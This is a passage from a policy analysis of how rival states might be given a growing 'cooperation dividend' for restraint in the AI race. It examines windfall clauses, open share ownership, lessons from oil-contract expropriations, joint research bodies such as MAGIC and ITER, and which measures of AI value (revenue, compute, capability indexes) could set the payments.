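| $10 trillion | 3.7% | $1.5 trillion | 14.9% |
| $26.8 trillion | 10% | $4.8 trillion | 18.1% |
| $100 trillion | 37.3% | $41.4 trillion | 41.4% |

When profit doubles from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the payout triples. The payout therefore grows faster than profit, which suits a growing temptation to abandon restraint. But the clause pays almost nothing until one company earns more than 1% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had. A government that joined a restraint agreement would therefore receive little until AI was already transforming the economy. Even a company that earned all of world output would pay only 47% of it, so these rates never reach the even split that ends the race in Tan's model.

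The money would also go to all of humanity. If the fund divided it equally per person, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive around $83 billion of the $488 billion, or 1.7% of the company's profit. In Tan's formula, a unit paid to the rival counts twice as much as one given to a third party, because giving money to a third party makes winning worse without making losing any better. The payout on a $5 trillion profit would therefore raise the value at which a state rushes by only about 13%.

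*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies this reasoning to companies. Those that sign compete for a smaller prize, and the prize feels smaller the more they dislike the causes that receive the money. The model's term for this dislike is "donation enmity". A government would probably dislike paying a military rival far more than paying for malaria nets, so a dividend for a rival should weaken the motive to win more than a charitable clause of the same size. The same dislike also makes a leader less willing to sign.

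Timing also affects how willing companies are to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit and would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise cost it about $650 million, not much more than the $447 million that the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. If the chance were 20%, the promise would cost $13 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore wanted companies to sign early, before anyone knew who would win.

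Washington and Beijing face the same difficulty. If each has an even chance of winning, a mutual promise that the winner will give the other 25% of the prize doesn't change what either can expect on average. If one has a 75% chance, the promise shifts an average of an eighth of the prize from the leader to the other side. To accept, the leader would need to value a calmer race at more than that. The other side has more reason to accept, but only if it believes the leader will pay.

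Courts would enforce the clause. The company would sign a contract with a distributor, the body that hands out the money, and the distributor could sue if the company did not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues try to close the obvious loopholes by counting the profits of subsidiaries and requiring a company that sells its AI business to a non-signatory to pay a share of the sale price. But they acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might be able to defeat lawsuits or corrupt the officials who hear them.

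A rival government might also worry that Washington would tax the windfall and spend it at home. The clause cannot override taxes, and O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that a suitable tax replace it, so that companies don't pay twice. To protect the payments, the agreement would have to bind the US government as well as its companies. The government could, for example, collect a fixed percentage of AI revenue and transfer it abroad. It has the power to do this, and it has already claimed a cut of some chip sales to China. But Congress could repeal the transfer, and American courts probably wouldn't stop it.

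Recipients would also get paid under the clause whether or not they restrained themselves. For it to work as a cooperation dividend, the contract would have to require the distributor to suspend payments to any state that inspectors found in breach, and both sides would have to accept the inspectors' verdict.

### Owning part of the leader

A partner could also own part of the companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy their shares. Rivals of the host country could buy too, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom describes the proposal as close to the status quo and says he doesn't hold it with great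 conviction.

Bostrom hopes that shares would give rivals an alternative to racing, since they would profit from the leader's success. By Tan's formula, a 20% stake raises the value at which a state rushes, from 1 to about 1.7. The leader could sell the stake at the market price and still discourage racing, because a rival that had already paid for it would no longer weigh the price when deciding whether to race.

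Shares also adjust to unexpected growth in AI's value. Their price already includes the growth that investors expect, so holders gain most when AI becomes more valuable than predicted. The temptation to break out is then also larger than the negotiators planned for, and a payment schedule written into a treaty would not rise to match it.

An ownership stake is hard to withdraw. If Washington confiscated China's shares after a breach, it would do what Bostrom's safeguards are meant to prevent, and every other foreign shareholder would worry about losing their own shares. If it left them alone, China would keep its reward despite breaking the agreement. A state planning a breakout could also sell its shares first. A custodian in a third country could solve part of the problem by holding the shares, forbidding sales without long notice, and passing on dividends only while inspectors certified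 compliance.

Voting rights are another possible incentive. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares that all earn profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. The classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and he suggests that the United States could use access to them as a bargaining chip. A partner in a restraint agreement might value influence over the leading company more than the income. But granting that influence is also closer to sharing power, which a leader will resist.

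Stakes in American companies alone would not commit China to sharing if a Chinese laboratory won the race. Sharing in both directions would require a joint fund with shares in both countries' laboratories. If the fund owned 40% of every laboratory and divided its income equally between the two countries, the loser would receive 20% of the winner's profits. For the loser to receive half, the fund would have to own every laboratory outright.

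Profits are also only part of what a government hopes to gain from AI. In Tan's model, the prize includes military and political dominance, which nobody can pay out as a dividend. If profits make up a third of the prize, an even split of profits gives the follower only a sixth of the total, and the threshold rises from 1 to 1.5 instead of disappearing.

Bostrom doubts that the offer would be enough by itself. He expects the host government to restrict foreign sales of the strongest AI on security grounds, and he thinks a country such as China might continue its own projects even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to honour it. He writes that shares would "certainly" not persuade American rivals to abandon their efforts at present, though they might reduce the urgency. He thinks this could change if it became clear that racing carried an extreme risk of human extinction,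 but a government would also need the least persuading in that case.

It is equally doubtful that the leader would consent. CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment, can block purchases that would give foreigners control of sensitive companies, or require that their shares carry no votes. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that governments already control the spread of AI tightly because it has military uses. It also notes that earlier promises to share benefits, from outer space to medicines developed with other countries' genetic resources, mostly failed to reduce inequality between states. Those promises were made to countries with little leverage, and a rival that could restart a frontier programme would be in a stronger position to obtain its share.

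To make the host's promises credible, Bostrom suggests treaties and placing data centres and model weights in several countries. He also describes a system in which foreign governments hold cryptographic keys, and data centres in the United States keep running only while enough of those governments send a regular signal. No single country could shut the data centres down, but a group could if the United States seized the company. This would let foreign governments enforce shareholders' rights without relying on American courts. It would also let them cut off computing power that the US military might come to rely on.

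### The record of oil and mining contracts

Bostrom points to oil and mining companies as a model for protecting investments abroad. Their contracts also have a long history of coming under strain when the resource becomes more valuable. A company spends billions on an oilfield before it earns anything. Once the wells are producing, the host government can expropriate them, or take them over by law, but it then loses the company's skills and future investment and scares off other investors. The host government is like a state tempted to break a restraint agreement, and the oil price is like AI's value.

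Suppose a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce. The table compares three contracts that give the government the same income when the barrel sells for $40. If the government took over the field, it could gain roughly what the company keeps.

| Government's take | Government gets at $40 | Company keeps at $40 | Government gets at $100 | Company keeps at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $10 a barrel | $10 | $10 | $10 | $70 |
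| Royalty of 25% of the price | $10 | $10 | $25 | $55 |
| Royalty that rises from 25% to 65% | $10 | $10 | $65 | $15 |

When the price rises, the government's potential gain from a takeover grows sevenfold under the fixed fee. It still grows more than fivefold under a constant royalty, because production costs do not rise with the price. Only the rising royalty keeps the gain close to its original size. A share of AI revenue could have the same weakness as the constant royalty if running AI systems became cheaper, because the profit left to the leader would grow faster than its revenue.

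In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1994) model a contract between a company and a government that no court can enforce. The company stops investing if the government seizes its property. Under the best agreement, investment starts small and grows over time, and the government waits for its income. Ray later found the same pattern in self-enforcing agreements generally.

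There is fairly strong evidence that booms raise the risk of expropriation. *Price or Politics?* (Duncan, 2006) found that governments in developing countries were more likely to expropriate in the mining industry when mineral prices were high. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), which covers takeovers around the world from 1960 to 2006, found that governments nationalised more often when oil was expensive and when political institutions were weak. The result held when each country was compared with itself over time, so it does not merely reflect some countries always being more inclined to nationalise.

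Venezuela and Ecuador both took a larger share of oil revenue as prices rose. In the 1990s, when oil was cheap, Venezuela attracted foreign companies to the heavy oil of the Orinoco Belt with a royalty of only 1% for the early years. As prices climbed, the government raised the royalty to 16.67% in 2004, added a new tax in 2006, and in 2007 demanded a majority stake for the state oil company, PDVSA. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their projects. In Ecuador, foreign companies' contracts gave the state little of a price rise. A 2006 law gave it at least half of any revenue from prices above the level at signing, and the government raised that share to 99% the following year.

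Countries with strong courts also change the terms. Britain introduced an extra tax on North Sea oil profits in 2002 at 10%, raised it to 20% in 2006 and 32% in 2011, and cut it back to 10% after prices collapsed. Companies kept their fields throughout. Britain was in effect indexing its share through repeated tax changes, which left investors uncertain for years about the next one.

It is less clear how far rising royalties prevent expropriation. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, analysed 2,468 oil and gas agreements from 38 countries. Governments that depend on oil would like a steady income, and large companies can bear the risk of price swings more easily. But if a contract gives the government the same income at every price, the company makes huge profits in a boom, and the government is tempted to take over. Stroebel and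 van Benthem therefore predicted that governments would get steadier income where expropriation would harm them more and where they were less able to run the fields themselves, and that elsewhere their income would follow the price more closely. The agreements fitted both predictions.

This is evidence that companies and governments see an indexed share as protection against a breach, but it does not measure how many takeovers the protection prevented. Simply comparing contracts with and without price-linked terms would be misleading, because the countries most likely to expropriate are the ones that get those terms. Contracts with the terms could therefore fail more often even if the terms helped.

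Just as a government that can't run an oilfield gains little from seizing it, a state with few engineers and chips gains little from breaking out of an AI restraint agreement. China has both, so it resembles the countries whose oil contracts had to follow the oil price closely.

Engel and Fischer (2010) considered a stronger remedy in *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts under Threat of Expropriation*. In their model, expropriation becomes likely when the company's profits are high, so the best contract keeps profits from getting that high. The government auctions the contract to the company that will accept the least total revenue, in present value. A boom then cannot raise the company's profits enough to make expropriation likely. An AI agreement could similarly cap what the leader keeps and pass the rest to its partners. But the cap would remove the leader's reason to earn more, or at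 least to report it, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues insist that a company should always keep part of any extra profit.

A share can also fail because the payer controls when it starts. Under the agreement for Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project in Russia's far east, Russia received a small royalty from the start but would get its larger share of output only after the foreign companies had recovered their costs. In 2005 Shell, which led the project, announced that the cost would double to about $20 billion, which delayed Russia's larger share while oil prices were rising. The next year Russian officials threatened the project over environmental violations, and Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, bought a majority for $7.45 billion. AI companies could postpone a share of profits in the same way by spending their income on new data centres, so a partner would be safer with a share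 of revenue.

When a resource contract breaks down, the company can often turn to arbitrators outside the host country. In 2018 an international tribunal ordered PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, to pay ConocoPhillips about $2 billion, and ConocoPhillips used court orders to seize PDVSA's oil and facilities on Caribbean islands. PDVSA agreed to a settlement, paid several hundred million dollars and then stopped. Arbitration didn't reverse the breach, but it made it expensive because PDVSA had property within reach of foreign courts. Governments are usually immune from such seizures, so a partner collecting an AI dividend from a state would need collateral in a third country before the payments began.

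## Pooling research and sharing its results

A state that relies on payments can lose them whenever the payer changes its mind, whereas in joint research both states contribute and both use the results. Suppose two states each make 10 discoveries a year on their own. If they divide the work to avoid duplication and share the results, each gets 20. The extra 10 are the cooperation dividend, and a state loses them if it breaks the agreement and its partner stops sharing.

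This dividend can grow without anyone measuring AI's value, because scientists use AI to do research. If better models double the number of discoveries, each state gets 40, and the benefit of cooperating rises from 10 to 20. But research will not always speed up as fast as AI improves. If a drug takes four years in the laboratory and six in clinical trials, and AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the drug still takes 6.4 years. In fields where AI makes research very cheap, a state could also do all of it alone and would need a partner less.

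The members could run a joint frontier laboratory that develops highly capable AI for all of them. They could instead cooperate only on safety research, which looks for ways to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Or they could use existing AI to work together on science and medicine. Only the frontier laboratory requires building the technology that a restraint agreement restricts.

### A shared frontier laboratory

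Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft. They would also deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

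MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger models only after proving that these are safe. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first benefits to be scientific and medical results from narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sharing a result with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, the members would also share the economic gains.

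Any state could join MAGIC, but few people would see its research. Scientists would pass strict background checks, face prison for revealing secrets and promise not to do similar work after leaving. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues think governments would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety, though they do not examine whether governments would accept the ban.

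*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That ceiling is only about six times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The members' dividend could then grow only as far as better algorithms and data allowed.

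Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a milder design in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops advanced AI or buys access to it, then distributes it to members. It would not need a monopoly. They suggest, more speculatively, that membership could reward states for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The Collaborative could exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that had joined the wider agreement. A neutral group with strong AI of its own would also make it less dangerous to fall behind in a race.

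Giving the joint laboratory a monopoly would make inspection easier. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that if states keep large data centres, inspectors have to distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones. If only the joint laboratory has enough computing power, inspectors mainly need to track chips. But a state or group of states could capture the laboratory and shut the others out of its benefits.

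To prevent this, Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss technical locks that would let a training run start only with the consent of all the major powers. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's data centre than to their own. The members could also build the laboratory somewhere any major power could destroy it with a conventional strike. A state that used either measure to punish a breach would stop the dividend for every member at once, including itself.

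The closest precedent, the American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, proposed international control of nuclear technology, but governments never adopted its plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Some proposals leave China out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores a project for the United States, its allies and Western companies, an idea often called a "CERN for AI". European countries founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory, because accelerators were becoming too expensive for each to build alone, and frontier AI has similarly high fixed costs. An allied laboratory could reward allies for restraint, but it would also give China a stronger rival and a reason to race.

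### A fee for pooling resources

Laboratories could also pool resources while remaining separate. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary matchmaker that pairs AI laboratories whose data, computing power or discoveries complement each other. Pooling makes both more capable, so they deploy their systems sooner and have less time for safety research. The matchmaker charges each pair a fee equal to the added risk and spends the money on safety research.

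Kapelko builds on Tan's model, in which rivals rush to deploy AI. A system that gets τ years of safety research is safe with probability 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how quickly the research makes progress. A catastrophe costs D, the value of each laboratory's AI grows at a rate of μ a year, and a deal multiplies the pair's combined value by k. The fee is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

The last part of the formula is the time saved. If k is 1.1 and μ is 0.2, the deal gives each laboratory about half a year's growth at once, for a total of about one year. The first part, λe^(−λτ), is how far the chance of a safe system falls for each year of safety research lost. In Tan's example, D was 10 and the system had an 80% chance of being safe. If reaching 80% took five years of research, λ is about 0.32, and each lost year lowers the chance by 6.4 percentage points. The fee is then 0.064 × 10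 × 1, or 0.64.

Adding the half-years gives the right total if each of the two laboratories loses 10 in a catastrophe and nobody else is harmed. A fee that covered harm to the rest of the world would have to be much higher.

The gain from pooling is often smaller than the fee here, although Kapelko expects it to exceed the fee comfortably. Two laboratories worth V each gain a tenth of their combined value, or 0.2V, which covers the fee only when V is above 3.2. A larger k does not help, because it raises the gain and the fee in the same proportion. In Tan's example, the rush to deploy begins when AI is worth 1, so laboratories would have no reason to use the matchmaker until long after the race had become dangerous.

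Above that value, the gain from pooling keeps growing with AI's value, like an indexed dividend, and at 6.4 it is twice the fee. Kapelko later describes the fee as proportional to the laboratories' combined value, but the formula contains no such term, and a 10% jump saves the same amount of time at any value. The matchmaker would exclude laboratories it caught making private deals, so laboratories would lose more by being caught as AI became more valuable.

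The scheme also assumes that private deals are expensive, because laboratories must find matching assets, agree on who owns the results and check that the other side complies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how laboratories cooperate today, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had six members, all American. The public knows very little about how these companies share information. If pooling became profitable enough, laboratories could afford to arrange it themselves and avoid the fee.

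The matchmaker must also fund research that makes AI safer without making it more capable. Kapelko shows that arranging more deals cannot make safety research catch up once the share of the funded research that advances capability passes a critical level. That level is lower when deployment is near or much safety work remains. There is also no accepted way to measure D or λ, a problem Kapelko compares to estimating the damage from carbon emissions.

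The scheme's main limitation for a restraint agreement is political. Kapelko concedes that export controls and investment reviews make a deal between American and Chinese government programmes highly unlikely. The matchmaker would mostly pair companies within one country, which would give a rival government no reason to hold back.

### Joint safety research

In Gan's model, matched safety research kept a pause going for almost seven months longer. A shared institution could do more of this research. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models, and it would publish its safety findings. As an incentive, states that joined would jointly own its other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Because nonmembers would also get the safety findings, the dividend from joining would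 come mostly from these by-products, which may be worth little.

Companies may refuse to give the project their models because participants could copy the weights, imitate a model from its answers or learn how to build it. Ho and colleagues note that some work needs less access. Researchers can design safety tests through an API. They need the weights to study a model's internal workings, but they can often use an older model.

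*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the British and American AI safety institutes share standards for testing and managing risk with their counterparts in other countries by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities also helps people misuse the model. By default, they should withhold model weights, algorithmic secrets and the results of tests on unreleased models. The counterparts are mostly in friendly countries, so a rival could expect less.

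*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies the same dangers in cooperation between rivals. Joint work can advance AI's capabilities, reveal sensitive information and give a partner opportunities to do harm. Research on inspection methods is more promising because both governments have to trust the methods and can test them together. This research would make the agreement easier to enforce, but its value to a member would not rise much with AI's profits.

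### What happened at ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is one of the models for the AI Safety Project. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which signed the founding agreement in 2006. The EU, as host, pays five elevenths of the construction cost and each of the others pays one eleventh. Whatever its share of the cost, every member may use all of the project's inventions for free in publicly funded fusion research, and can license them for commercial fusion on equal terms.

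Members make about 90% of their contributions in kind, by manufacturing parts at home and shipping them to the site. Governments like this arrangement because their money goes to their own companies, which learn to build reactors. Members even split the work on single components. South Korea is responsible for four sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and Europe for five, and six members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets.

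This makes ITER harder to build. It also makes the total cost harder to know, because each member values its own parts differently. In 2006 the members expected to finish in about ten years for roughly €5 billion. By 2016 the estimate was around €20 billion, and the first experiments were planned for 2025. After engineers found vessel sections that did not fit properly and cracked cooling pipes, ITER's managers announced in 2024 that research would begin in 2034 and the project would cost another €5 billion.

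Delays make a research dividend much weaker. A government that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's would count results due in ten years at 35% of their eventual worth, and results due in 28 years at 5%. Splitting up an AI laboratory's work to satisfy its members could cause similar delays, and the results might also be out of date when they arrived.

ITER has survived a member's withdrawal and serious conflicts among its members. The United States left in the late 1990s after Congress stopped the funding, then rejoined in 2003. India and China both stayed after their soldiers killed one another in a border clash in 2020. Russia remained a member after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a large magnet coil left St Petersburg for France that November.

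Under the founding agreement, no member could withdraw in the first ten years, and one that withdraws later still owes its full share of the construction cost. The EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. Members also need one another's parts, so excluding one of them would delay the project for everyone.

These features help a laboratory last, but they are poorly suited to a cooperation dividend, since Russia kept its place even after invading a neighbour. An AI programme would have to make each member's access depend on inspection and avoid relying on any member for parts that the programme could not replace.

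Scientific cooperation can also be hard to withdraw completely. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 but kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow that Russia dominates. A year later, according to *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026), 244 of the institute's researchers and their family members still had access to CERN's sites. The Czech Republic, Moldova and Poland had left the institute by then.

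### The US–China science agreement

The United States and China already have a framework for joint research. They signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, which lapsed in August 2024, and renewed it that December for five years. It now covers basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), published by ECNS, the English-language site of the state-run China News Service, described cooperation as continuing in May in fields such as public health, environmental science and disaster prevention, with new rules on data and intellectual property.

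The renewal shows that the two governments can agree on joint science during a dispute over technology, though they did so by leaving out the technology in dispute. Even the remaining cooperation is under strain. Peng (2026), in *Science in the crosshairs*, reported in July that political friction may be dismantling decades of shared discovery.

A joint programme on AI for medicine would fit the agreement's public-health work, but the two governments would have to relax its exclusion of AI. They would also have to make scientific cooperation conditional on restraint in AI development, which the present agreement does not do.

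### Outsiders, speed and secrecy

A research dividend can fail because outsiders get the results anyway, because the research speeds up the development that the agreement restricts, or because security rules leave members with little benefit. The table shows how much each design suffers from these problems.

| Design | Do outsiders get the results? | Does it speed up restricted AI? | Do security rules keep results from members? |
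|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier laboratory | Not if its security holds | Yes, unless it holds itself back | Yes, most of the research |
| Matchmaker | Not the pooled data or computing power | Yes, and the fee is meant to offset this | Partly, because partners protect trade secrets |
| Joint safety research | Yes, most of them | Sometimes | Partly, especially test methods |
| Joint science and medicine | Yes, unless members patent or delay them | Very little | Rarely |

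As with Plan A's open research, the dividend is zero if the two states in the opening example publish everything, because a state that leaves can still read its partner's results. This problem is worst for safety research, because denying the latest safety methods to a state that broke out would make its AI more likely to cause a catastrophe that also harmed its former partners.

Members of a science programme could charge outsiders to use its patents, or see the results a year before anyone else. But refusing a medicine to patients because their government had broken an AI agreement would be hard to defend, and companies in that country might copy the drug anyway.

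The frontier laboratory can keep its models from outsiders, but it combines the best researchers and much of the computing power of several countries. If it worked at full speed, it could reach dangerous AI sooner than any member would have alone. If it advanced only after proving each model safe, as MAGIC would, the dividend could stop growing for years while researchers looked for a proof and the temptation to break out kept rising. MAGIC could also help outsiders by accident. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a leaked technique for getting the same abilities from a smaller model could make the largest existing models much more capable.

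Keeping the research secret reduces these dangers, but members then receive finished products they cannot examine. A government could not tell whether the laboratory had withheld a discovery because it was dangerous or because another member wanted it withheld. Giving every member's scientists full access would remove this doubt, but they could take the knowledge home and use it in a breakout. Finished products might still be enough for a state with no frontier programme, since it would otherwise have neither the products nor the knowledge.

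Joint research in science and medicine carries the least risk, because members can share a new drug or crop without revealing how to train a stronger model. This research could reward smaller states, or a government that already doubts it would win a race. But neither better medicines nor a share of older AI discoveries is likely to restrain a government that expects a breakout to bring lasting dominance.

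## Choosing the measure of AI's value

Pooled research and access to any model older than six months both become more valuable as AI improves, so nobody has to measure AI's value to make these benefits grow. Cash payments don't grow automatically. If the leader pays in money, or promises a set number of rented chips, the two governments need a rule that converts some measure of AI's value into the size of the next payment.

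The measure of AI's value used to set the dividend should track the temptation to break out, because a dividend tied to anything else will eventually be too small. Since the payer gains from a low reading and the recipient from a high one, both governments need to be able to check the measure, and neither government's companies should be able to manipulate it easily. It also needs to be up to date. If the temptation doubles every year and the measure is six months late, each payment is only 71% of what it should be. The payer can correct for a steady delay by paying 41% more from the start, but that won't be enough if the delay lengthens when AI is moving fastest.

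Every candidate measure is a proxy, because nobody can directly measure the temptation to abandon restraint, which includes military advantage and each government's private opinion of its own engineers.

### Five stand-ins and one starting sum

Company revenue is the easiest measure to understand. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, roughly its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In August 2026 Reuters put it above $65 billion for the end of July, citing an unnamed source. While preparing to sell shares to the public, the company then disclosed run-rates of about $71 billion as of 30 September and $81 billion as of 31 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) traces the last figure to the company's filing with the US stock-market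 regulator.

A foreign government had no way to check the August figure, so it could do little with it. The filing is much better evidence, since a company that misstates its revenue to American investors risks prosecution. But it covers only one company. OpenAI filed confidentially in June and may not list its shares until 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*.

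Installed computing power is the amount of AI hardware running in data centres. Under an agreement like MIRI's draft, inspectors would count the chips anyway, so collecting this number would take almost no extra work. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was 329% higher than a year earlier. Spending also rises when chips or electricity become more expensive, so it is an imperfect measure of capacity, but the increase is close to the fourfold yearly growth in capacity that Gan assumes.

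Another candidate is a capability index, such as the one Epoch AI used to estimate how far free models lag. It draws on 41 benchmarks (standardised tests) and gives models higher scores for doing well on the harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 167 on another Epoch page from the same month. Epoch AI projects a score of about 169 for early December by extending the trend in data from 1 September.

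The length of tasks that AI can complete is a different kind of capability measure. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the longest task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its January 2026 table lists GPT-5 at 214 minutes. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that length with its current tasks. METR called its June figures "not robust".

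The remaining candidate, AI's estimated effect on national output, comes closest to what economists mean by value. But to calculate it, they have to estimate what output would have been without AI, and they disagree widely. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise American output by less than 2% over ten years. A year earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs suggested 7% for the whole world over a similar period. Statistical offices also take years to settle their estimates of output, so a dividend based on them would arrive late and then change.

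The table shows what a dividend of 10 units a year, agreed in the third quarter of 2025, would have become a year later if it had grown in proportion to each measure. It omits output because there is no agreed figure for it.

| Measure | Change over the year | Dividend that began at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion | 123 |
| METR's task length | 3.6 hours to at least 16 hours, by May | At least 45 |
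| Anthropic's spending on computing | Up 329%, comparing the first nine months of each year | 43 |
| Epoch AI's index | 150 to 166 | 11 |

Suppose the temptation doubled over that year, so that the dividend should have reached 20. A payer who had tied the dividend to revenue would have paid six times that amount, and one who had tied it to the index would have paid little more than half of it.

### Why the index needs a price per point

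The figure of 11 in the last row is meaningless, because the index has no natural zero. Epoch AI pins Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. If it had pinned them at 30 and 50, every gap between models would be the same, but the rise to GPT-6 Astra would have been from 50 to 66, or 32% instead of 11%. Likewise, a day that warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius has not become twice as hot, since the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68.

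The agreement should therefore set a payout per point. It should also fix the two anchor models and their scores, because Epoch AI says it may revisit them, which would change the size of a point.

The simplest rule adds a fixed sum for each point, say 1 unit. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, this dividend would go from 10 to 80 in five years, while a temptation that doubled every year would grow 32-fold. A rule that raises the dividend by a fixed percentage per point can keep up with that growth, but somebody has to choose the percentage. If the negotiators think AI's value doubles every 14 points, each point must add about 5%, and the dividend for GPT-6 Astra is 22 units. If they think value rises by 20% every 14 points, each point adds 1.3%, and the dividend is 12. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point rise roughly matched a doubling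 of METR's task length. If value followed task length, each point would add 15%, and the dividend would be 92.

The index can't be used to tell which of these is right, because it measures capability and the dividend depends on value. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the institute's index, met its standard for employees. A score can therefore rise for some time before employers can hand over whole jobs, and their demand for AI could then jump while the score barely moved.

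The rate at which scores rise can also change. Before the release of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. Negotiators who used that trend and assumed that value doubled every year would have set the dividend to grow by about 12% per point. At 14 points a year, it would have grown fivefold annually.

Even at 5% per point, small uncertainties in the score change the dividend substantially. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the dividend would be 37% larger at the top of that range than at the bottom. Old scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September and 162 in Lee's later comparison. The dividend depends on the choice of tests too. In Lee's comparison, the highest mathematics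 score was 170 (GPT-6 Astra) and the highest software engineering score was 167 (Claude Fable 5.1), so a dividend tied to mathematics would have been 16% larger than one tied to software engineering.

A more drastic example is the index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. On 1 September, it gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had ever measured. Days later it changed the index's make-up, and the same model's score fell to 53, the figure that Improvado, a marketing-software firm, used in its comparison of leading models. A dividend proportional to that index would have lost a fifth of its value in a week, although no model had got worse.

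### How a measure loses track of the temptation

Revenue leaves out much of what a rival government wants from AI. A military unit might pay very little for a model it uses to break into foreign networks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic reserves Mythos, the version of its strongest model with fewer restrictions on cyber security and biology, for organisations that apply for approval. This requirement limits the number of customers for the uses that worry governments most.

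Revenue also falls when prices fall unless customers buy more, and AI prices fall fast. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra did in September at roughly 15% of the cost per task. If customers kept buying the same amount of work, revenue from it would drop by 85%, while a state planning a breakout could do nearly seven times as much with the same budget. Customers have bought far more, which is why Anthropic's revenue has grown. But its growth was uneven, at 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026, and a dividend tied to revenue would have been just as uneven.

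Companies can also choose where to report their income. An office software company could add AI features at no extra charge and record all the revenue as software sales, or it could sign contracts through a subsidiary that the agreement did not name. A government that has to pay out a share of AI revenue would have little reason to stop this.

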